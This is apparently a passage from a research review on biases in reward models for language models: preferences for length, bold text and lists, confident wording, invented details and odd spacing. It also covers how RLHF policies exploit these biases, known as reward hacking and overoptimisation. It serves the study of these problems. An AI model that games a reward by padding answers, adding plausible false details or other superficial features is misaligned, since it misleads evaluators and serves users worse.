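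Some penalty for verbosity is reasonable, since most people would rather read 171 words than 477 that reach the same result. But in all four newer models, verbosity sometimes lowers a correct answer's score below that of an incorrect one, which Fein and colleagues count as a bias. They think the developers overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data.

The correlation between score and response length would have been misleading for these models. On RewardBench 2, it is 0.37 for the Allen Institute model and ranges from 0.27 to 0.47 for the three Skywork models, which suggests that all four have the usual preference for long answers. But the responses differ in quality and answer different prompts, so the correlation can be positive even if a padded version of the same solution would score lower.

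The mathematics test includes no verbose incorrect solutions, so we can't fully separate penalising length from difficulty in following long solutions. A reward model that has trouble following reasoning beyond 300 words would also do worse on the verbose versions, even if it didn't penalise length itself. The researchers checked the original solutions for correctness but do not report checking the longer rewrites, and the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them might have introduced some errors.

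Another result favours their explanation. When they removed a direction associated with verbosity from the reward models' internal representations, three of the four newer models regained most of their lost accuracy. But they found that direction by comparing the same kinds of concise and verbose solutions, so it may also reflect other differences between the solutions, such as clumsy rewriting.

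The penalty may appear mainly when a solution is far longer than it needs to be. Among 64 solutions that a small model wrote to the same mathematics problem, the newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.02 to +0.03).

### Hedged answers and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models treat expressions of uncertainty. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. Because the wording is fixed, no language model had to rewrite the responses, so these pairs have fewer unintended differences than the mathematics pairs.

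They argue that a reward model with some knowledge of the subject should rank the four possible responses in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect

All five models broke this order across four sets of questions. On average, hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against an incorrect one by 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases, although admitting doubt was the better response.

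The preference for direct answers over hedged ones is partly defensible, because it is reasonable for a reward model that can identify the correct answer to score the direct version higher. The researchers therefore separated the questions each reward model could answer from those it could not. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, this distinction made little difference for the Skywork Llama model, which preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

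The Allen Institute model performed better on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers, where the two figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. It was also an exception to the general pattern because it gave higher scores to hedged wrong answers than to direct ones on those questions.

The same study found that all five reward models often preferred agreeing with a user's wrong answer to correcting it.

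Reward models may also favour writing that resembles the output of particular language models. To measure this resemblance, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses by 24 language models and calculated the probability that each of ten models assigned to each response, adjusting for length. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure. A high result means that the text is typical of that model in particular, rather than ordinary prose that any model might produce.

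The correlations between this measure and the reward were mostly weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 for the five reward models, ignoring sign. But all five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The strongest of these correlations corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the ranking of rewards.

The researchers suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. However, this part of the study has no edited pairs, and the objections to correlations between score and length apply here too. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better than text typical of Llama 2, an older model that accounts for two of the ten styles. The reward models also did not consistently favour the language model they were built from. For example, the smallest Skywork model is based on Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores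 correlated slightly negatively (−0.05) with that model's style.

### Searching for unknown biases

The tests described so far all start with a feature that someone already suspects. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new ones, again using the Skywork Llama model. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and opinions about politicians, and generated prompts for each. Several small and medium-sized language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then used the scored answers to propose features that seemed to go with high scores.

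The search tested each proposal with edited pairs, measuring the change in the reward model's score and how often a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the edited version. Each round dropped some of the weakest proposals and kept those that best combined a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A proposal that lowered the score could therefore survive for a while, because an increase became a requirement only after the last round. A language model wrote variations on the survivors, and the cycle repeated, for five rounds in the main runs. One line of proposals developed like this:

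| Proposed feature | Average change in score | Judge preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to text with typos and repeated words, but higher scores to text with extra spaces. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that the badly spaced version is preferred. The effect also appeared on most other topics that called for conversational, plain-text answers.

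Statistics on ordinary responses could hardly have revealed this bias, since none of the sampled answers had triple spacing before editing. A policy might never discover it for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not learn to exploit a bias triggered by text very unlike its usual output.

On questions about events that never happened, one proposed feature was a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. This led the researchers to test invented details more generally. Adding plausible false details raised the score by an average of 2.52, equivalent to a predicted preference of about 93% for the edited version, but the judge preferred that version only 16% of the time. An ordinary language model can easily produce such details.

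To rule out false alarms, the researchers tested the surviving features on prompts that the search had not used, with three different language models making the edits, and corrected for the number of features tested. They also removed duplicates and features that people would not object to. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on another set of new prompts, 10 of the 17 had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge. The researchers also checked the edits by having another language model guess from the pairs which feature had changed, and it was nearly always right.

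Despite these results, the method can miss length and format biases. The language models had instructions to keep responses about the same length when editing them, so the main search could not find a simple preference for longer text. The search also reports only features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both overvalue bold text, as most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' table did, the search will treat that preference as correct.

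He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain individual scores. The model is given a prompt, two responses and which one scored higher, and it proposes reasons for the difference. The researchers test each reason by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score.

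Requiring the score to rise when a feature is added and fall when it is removed guards against some of the side effects that RATE addresses. If the editing model always tidies the text, and the reward model scores tidy text higher, adding a feature will raise the score even if the feature is irrelevant. Removing the feature will tend to raise the score too, so the proposed reason fails the test.

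One example was about the colour made by mixing red and blue. FsfairX gave −0.66 to an answer with numbered points and −1.80 to a chatty paragraph with much the same content. Making the chatty answer more organised raised its score by 1.10, nearly all of the original gap, and making the numbered answer less organised lowered its score by 1.86.

The researchers used the results of these tests to train the explainer further. The share of its explanations for FsfairX that passed the tests with both edits rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's explanations. The tests count a change in score of any size. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of irrelevant explanations would pass both tests by chance, so 48% is better than chance but still a modest result.

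To look for biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations that passed both edits and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with human raters. From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they derived six suspected biases:

- padding that adds little substance
- formal or technical wording that makes the same content seem more expert
- repeating the user's own details back to them
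- mentioning related uses that the user did not ask about
- wording that is more definite than the evidence allows
- precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

Four of the six usually make an answer longer, so a test of length alone might combine several preferences. The last one complicates the results on hedging, because "with roughly 80–90% confidence" may raise a response's score where "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it. However, the two findings come from different reward models, and 50 pairs are enough to suggest a bias but too few to show how common it is.

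Both kinds of search find specific flaws to fix. He and colleagues used the flaws they found to write new training pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edits the weights of a reward model's final layer so that the model depends less on listed features such as length and confidence.

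## Training experiments with planted cues and set correlations

An edited pair can show that a reward model favours bold text, but not why. The preference might come from the labels, the language model it was trained from, or the training process. To separate these causes, researchers train several reward models in the same way on data that differ in one known respect. Any difference between the models then comes from the data or from chance variation between training runs.

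### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback. They took the 71,600 pairs whose responses' scores differed by more than one point and deleted those that contained the formatting under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of new pairs, each made up of a response with the formatting, marked as preferred, and the same response without it, marked as rejected. Finally, they trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and measured its preferences on their 200 edited pairs per pattern.

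| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83% | 80% |

In the combined run they planted more lists than bold text, because bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether they counted the 71,600 pairs before or after the deletion, which removed 57% of the data in a related experiment. So 0.7% is between about 215 and 500 pairs.

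The planted pairs make up less than 1% of the data, but they are enough because the two responses in each pair have the same words, and only the bold text can explain the label. If b is the reward model's bonus for bold text, the margin is b and the loss is −ln σ(b). The loss is 0.69 with no bonus, 0.13 with a bonus of 2 and 0.02 with a bonus of 4, and it keeps falling as b grows. The other pairs don't limit b, because the deletion left no bold text in them.

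With no planted cues, the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted responses does not fully remove the bias. The evidence for this is weak, because a model with no bias could easily score 57% on 200 pairs by chance, and another of their reward models, trained after deleting both kinds of formatting, preferred bold text only 49% of the time.

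Training with the formatted responses left in and nothing planted produced a preference of 89% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. UltraFeedback's ordinary labels therefore produced at least as strong a preference as the planted pairs did, although fewer than 2% of the responses contain bold text.

Such pairs can also weaken a bias. He and colleagues left the preferred response alone and rewrote the rejected one to add a suspected bias, such as padding. Reward models trained further on these pairs improved more on two tests of bias than models trained further on the same number of general preference pairs.

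### A cue that is sometimes wrong

Bold text perfectly predicted the label in Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted a less reliable cue. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The preferred response got the sentence in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs.

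They then tested each reward model on clean pairs, and again after adding the sentence to every rejected response. The table shows the resulting change in a standard reward model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training pairs with the sentence | In the preferred response 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

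The reward models mostly learned whether the cue marked preferred or rejected responses. Adding the sentence to rejected responses made them easier to identify if it had usually marked rejected responses in training, and lowered accuracy if it had usually marked preferred ones. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since in the middle row a sentence uncorrelated with the preference label lowered accuracy as much as one that predicted it correctly 70% of the time.

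These effects look small next to Zhang and colleagues' results, given how many pairs contained the sentence, partly because a cue that is right 70% of the time supports only a limited bonus. The loss is lowest when the bonus is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A larger bonus would add more loss in the 30% of cases where the cue is wrong than it would remove in the rest. The test is also less sensitive than a win rate on edited pairs, because its pairs differ in quality and a small bonus rarely changes their ranking.

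Reward scores still correlated with length after training with the planted sentence. On RM-Bench, the correlation was 0.48 for the reward model trained with the sentence in 40% of pairs and 0.47 for the one trained with it in 80%.

Li and colleagues also describe repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with bold text and lists planted together. However, their results for the ordinary reward model and the one trained on filtered data match Zhang and colleagues' published figures to the last digit, so these results can't count as independent confirmation.

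### Setting the correlation between two qualities

In these experiments, the cue was unrelated to the response's content. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* distinguishes bias that arises because preferred responses contain more of a cue from bias that arises because the cue correlates with a feature that matters.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied correlation using two features that both matter, the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback. They replaced the original labels with new ones based on a fixed rule:

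reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

For each pair of responses, they calculated the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between these differences was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models received only the texts and the labels. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions.

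| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reversed pairs are harder even for the reward model trained without any correlation, because the two features always favour different responses. The effect of the correlation is therefore the change from the top of each column to the bottom, which is a fall of 6.7 points on reversed pairs and 1.7 points on familiar ones. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would barely notice the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get from the real data.

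If one response is better on both truthfulness and instruction-following, any rule with positive weights will choose it, so the pair gives no information about the weights. Suppose instead that response A scores two points higher on truthfulness and response B scores one point higher on instruction-following. If the true rule weights truthfulness at 0.25 and instruction-following at 0.75, A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.75, so B wins. A reward model that weighted the two features equally would choose A, and only pairs like this, in which each response is better on one feature, can correct it.

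If the differences are normally distributed, the share of such pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. The share is 50% with no correlation, about 30% at 0.6 and about 14% at 0.9. In a training set of 15,000, the number of pairs that can correct the weights falls from 7,500 to roughly 2,200.

Because some of these pairs remain even at 0.9, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the failure as statistical, meaning that enough data would fix it under their causal assumptions. The numbers also depend on their reward model, a small network that used fixed text representations from Llama 3 8B. It got only 69% of familiar pairs right, even though a simple rule determined nearly all the labels. A reward model better at recognising truthfulness and instruction-following might lose less accuracy.

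They also tested a perfect correlation between the labellers' objective and the type of prompt. Some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and each group labelled only its own kind of prompt. All three types of reward model scored just under 55% when applying one group's objective to the other group's prompts. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of these mismatched combinations.

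### Balancing the lengths

Singhal and colleagues took the opposite approach, removing a correlation from natural data. Their three datasets were WebGPT (human labels), Stack (Stack Exchange upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic labels). For each dataset, they calculated how often choosing the longer response would match the label. They also trained reward models, used them to score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and averaged the within-set correlation between score and length. Differences between prompts therefore can't explain these correlations, which the table lists after each reward model's accuracy.

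| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by "choose the longer" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard training | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Length predicted the labels poorly in all three datasets, yet the standard reward models' scores correlated strongly with it. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, where length predicted the labels worst. A developer therefore can't estimate how much a reward model will favour length just by counting how often the longer response wins.

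To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens, then removed pairs from each group until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. This eliminated the positive correlation in WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by seven to nine points in all three datasets.

Part of that loss would be expected even if the reward model judged content as well as before, because the test data kept their original skew and a model that favours longer responses can pick some of the preferred ones by length alone. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least 11% for WebGPT and 26% for RLCD, judging by how often the longer response won.

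The WebGPT result means little, because a reward model with 52.6% accuracy has learned almost nothing about what people prefer. The Stack result is better evidence, because the balanced reward model there did clearly better than chance without favouring longer answers.

In RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to eliminate, and their analysis of training dynamics suggests that it comes from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response is preferred. But the reward model may instead have learned to reward something that usually accompanies length, such as detail, in which case its scores would rise with length even if length itself had no effect on them. Edited pairs could distinguish between these explanations.

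Li and colleagues report a similar result for a standard reward model trained on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. The preferred responses were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, yet the model tended to score longer responses higher on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53 between score and length. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss itself is prone to picking up such patterns. However, they calculated this correlation across responses to different prompts, and the preference for length could also come from the language model they started with.

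Adding mismatched answers worked best overall. Singhal and colleagues took a rejected response and marked it as preferred over a response to a different prompt, enlarging the dataset by 25%. This roughly halved the correlation in WebGPT and reduced it by about a third in the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. They did not design the method to target length, but it may do so indirectly, because the irrelevant responses that lost in the new pairs had won their original comparisons and so tended to be longer.

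They also trained on only the half of the pairs that an earlier reward model had been least confident about. This reduced accuracy on every dataset and left correlations high in WebGPT and RLCD.

With different labels, the correlation between reward and length can be negative. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length. This is a sensible thing to learn from those labels, because a short refusal is often the safest answer.

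Balancing can also remove a preference that people really have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing and another correction both weakened the correlation with length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

### Accurate rewards that fail in use

In all of these datasets, the true quality of a response is a matter of judgment. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using simulated robots, with a known formula defining the true reward for each task. They used these true rewards to label 52,326 pairs of recorded movements without error. They then trained small neural networks on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and used the learned rewards to train the robots.

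| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failing robots received higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so the training had worked and the fault was in the rewards.

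These errors came from gaps in the recorded movements and were not planted. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward network could predict the labels from how far forward of the mouth the spoon was. This works until the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward then keeps rising, and the robot moves the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to be slightly more common when the true reward was high, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

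Length could mislead a reward model in the same way as the spoon's position. If few training responses are longer than they need to be, "longer is better" and "long enough is better" fit the labels about equally well. The two rules differ only for responses longer than most in the data.

Tien and colleagues tested their explanation by removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number they removed. In the feeding task it did not improve, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the reward depends on. Length resembles the spoon's position, because a model that reads a response can't avoid receiving information about its length, and some of that information is useful.

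Accuracy on new pairs predicted success poorly. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Accuracy is more informative when the test data break the correlation in the training data. In later robotics work, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) measured accuracy on such data and found that it had a correlation of 0.92 with the robots' success.

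### When a stronger correlation does little harm

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained language models using imitation of example answers, DPO, and KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The stronger correlation did not always reduce performance.

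This result does not contradict the others, because Shuieh and colleagues measured task performance, not how much the models depended on the cue. A model can learn both the cue and the task, and the cue then doesn't lower performance until the two conflict. They also trained policies rather than separate reward models.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measured dependence on a cue in agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a search tool. The cue was a marker in the prompt. When at least 80% of the training examples with the marker needed the tool, the agents also searched when the marker appeared in mathematics problems, which did not need it. At 70% or less, this behaviour largely disappeared.

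Reward models show little sign of such a threshold. Choosing the longer answer matched at most 63% of the labels in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, but scores still correlated strongly with length. The difference may arise because an arbitrary marker has no meaning until training gives it one, whereas a long answer usually contains more that a reward model scores highly.

### From planted cues to natural ones

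Planting a cue in training data can show that the data can create a bias, but not that they caused a particular bias in a finished reward model. Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs and the ordinary UltraFeedback labels both led to a win rate of nearly 90% for bold text, but possibly for different reasons. Bold text was the only possible reason for the labels in the planted pairs, while in the ordinary pairs GPT-4 may have rewarded bold text itself, or better answers may have used it more often.

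The amount of bias in the training data isn't comparable either. Natural data usually contain many pairs in which a formatted response loses, and these limit the bonus a reward model can learn for formatting. Zhang and colleagues had deleted such pairs, so their result doesn't show that a few hundred biased labels would have the same effect in a large dataset full of formatted responses.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models typically depend on several correlated features, each of which carries some information about quality. Natural cues such as length, lists and bold text tend to appear together, so the effect of changing one in an experiment may not predict what happens when all three vary.

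Planted cues can also understate the problem, as *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found for a model trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. The study added cues to the input that either followed the human ratings or were independent of them. The model learned to use arbitrary cues, such as the letter A or B, but relied on them less than on cues that expressed a judgment of quality. Length and neat formatting are closer to the second kind, since readers often take them as signs of effort, so a reward model might learn them more readily than an arbitrary sentence or letter.

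## What happens when a model is optimised against a biased reward

A length bonus too small to change many rankings in a test set can still have a large effect on a policy, because optimisation selects for whatever raises the score.

### How selection enlarges a bonus

Suppose the answers a model might give to a prompt differ in quality and in length. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and the reward model computes

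reward = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × length

The reward also has a standard deviation of one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the average gain in each feature is

gain = 1.77 × weight × (spread of the feature)² / (spread of the reward)

Quality therefore rises by 1.41 units and length by 1.06. If ordinary answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the selected ones average about 253 words, even though length is unrelated to quality in this example.

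Quality is often harder to vary than length. A model that can't answer a question correctly can still produce 16 wrong answers of very different lengths. If we halve the spread of quality and change nothing else, the gain in quality drops to 0.49 units and the gain in length rises to 1.47, or about 73 words. The reward model still weights quality more heavily than length, but more than two-thirds of the increase in reward now comes from length.

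Gao and colleagues show that when a reward is the sum of true quality and independent noise, selecting for higher reward increases both in proportion to their variances. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue similarly, but informally, that policies shift towards superficial features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

Quality still rises in both versions of the example, so the user is worse off only if length itself harms them. In the second version, a random answer would serve the user better than the selected one if each unit of length cancelled out the benefit of more than a third of a unit of quality. In the first version, each unit of length would have to do four times as much harm.

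Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-16. With the original spreads and β at 0.1, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective raises quality by 8 units and length by 6. The starting model almost never writes answers like that, and the reward model was probably never trained on any, so we have no reason to expect its score to follow the same formula for them.

Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-n on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the reward model they had trained on data with planted bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the planted pairs, though usually by less.

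### Where the gains from PPO came from

Singhal and colleagues established length as a central problem in RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against the standard reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, the datasets described in the previous section. Answers became longer on all three.

To measure how much of the reward gain came with the extra length, they grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in ranges of 20 tokens. They then averaged the reward gains within each group, weighting each group by its number of answers.

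| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement disappears when answers of similar length are compared. Stack is different partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

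The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, which left little data for the comparison within groups. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together. With that penalty, the share not due to length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD.

Grouping answers by length can't separate padding from useful additions. The results show that the reward rose mainly through longer answers, but they don't show whether the extra words were useful.

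### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The comparison also includes using the formula without a KL penalty, and sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against the starting model.

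| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. Each win rate comes from 500 comparisons, so its standard error is about two percentage points, and the differences between the first two rows are too small to interpret.

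The judge was a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may themselves favour longer answers, in which case the length formula would win because of that bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than PPO with the length formula but did no better than chance. A preference for longer answers would explain the results on Stack well, since all four methods produced answers of similar length and had similar win rates there.

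The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model, under which repetitive filler is improbable. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to reach a target length may therefore learn to write more descriptive answers instead. If so, some of what looks like learning from preferences is a side effect of training for longer text under this penalty.

### Changes to PPO

If the lengthening came from PPO, changing PPO should stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

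- tripling the KL penalty
- rescaling the rewards using a running average and standard deviation
- leaving answers above a certain length out of training
- subtracting a penalty for length from the reward

The table shows the average length in tokens and the simulated win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
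| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |

Most of the changes that trained successfully reduced the lengthening, but none removed it. On RLCD, tripling the KL penalty didn't reduce it. The changes that failed to train suggest that PPO had trouble finding any other way to raise the reward.

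Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer length from 230 tokens to 128. The judge rated the shorter answers about as highly as the longer ones, but the reward model scored them 0.30 points lower. This is one of the clearest signs in these experiments that the reward model overvalued length. A judge biased toward longer answers would have made this result less likely.

Unlike the changes to PPO, training with the length-balanced reward model from the previous section produced a policy on Stack that wrote shorter responses than the starting model, averaging 148 tokens, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO.

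### Formatting and fresh samples

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training a policy on a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text and gave each method the same number of queries to the reward model.

In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected response. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote the responses for each new round. PPO also used new responses throughout training. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained each format, along with scores on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

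| Model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

All three methods increased both kinds of formatting, and the two online methods increased bold text far more than offline DPO did. The first round of iterative DPO produced about as much bias as offline DPO while using a third of the prompts. The extra formatting therefore came from the later rounds, not from more data.

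A rough calculation shows why fresh samples matter. If 0.4% of responses contain bold text, and this happens independently in each response, only about 2% of prompts will have any bold text among five samples. The reward model's bias toward bold text has no effect on the other 98%. Once the policy uses bold text in 4.2% of responses, about 19% of prompts will have at least one sample with bold text. The bias then affects more prompts, which makes bold text still more common in the next round.

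Fresh sampling may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference model at every round of iterative DPO, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not across all rounds combined. Their PPO runs started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Either the resets or the lower coefficient could have allowed more formatting.

Formatting can change a lot even without planted cues. Other researchers had earlier trained a model from the same starting point, using iterative DPO with a different reward model, and it used bold text in 41.5% of responses. Another group's PPO model, also trained from that starting point, used bold in only 7.9% of responses but lists in 57.4%. Online training therefore amplifies whichever preferences its reward model has.

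These policies also did better on AlpacaEval 2, but its judge may share the preference for formatting (see the next section). Their mathematics scores changed much less, with some rising and others falling. The table gives little evidence that formatting made the policies less capable, or that the more heavily formatted answers improved as much as their AlpacaEval scores did.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

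The experiments described so far measure the policy at one or a few points in training. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, so that they could track true quality throughout training. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

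The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly it turns into harm. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance at which further optimisation starts to lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

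Larger proxies and more preference data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated this kind of experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its new formula, which includes the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

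The gold score can't fall in the best-of-16 example, where more selection always raises quality, though less efficiently than it could. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, well-behaved noise would never make the gold score fall, so some other kind of error must be involved. One possibility is that the proxy's errors grow as responses become less like its training data, as happened with the robot's spoon in the previous section.

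The method can miss reward hacking through length and formatting, because the gold model was trained on human preferences and may favour length. If the gold model and its proxies both overrate padding, padded answers raise both scores and the curves show an improvement. The curves measure only the errors that the proxy doesn't share with the gold model.

### Errors that reward models share

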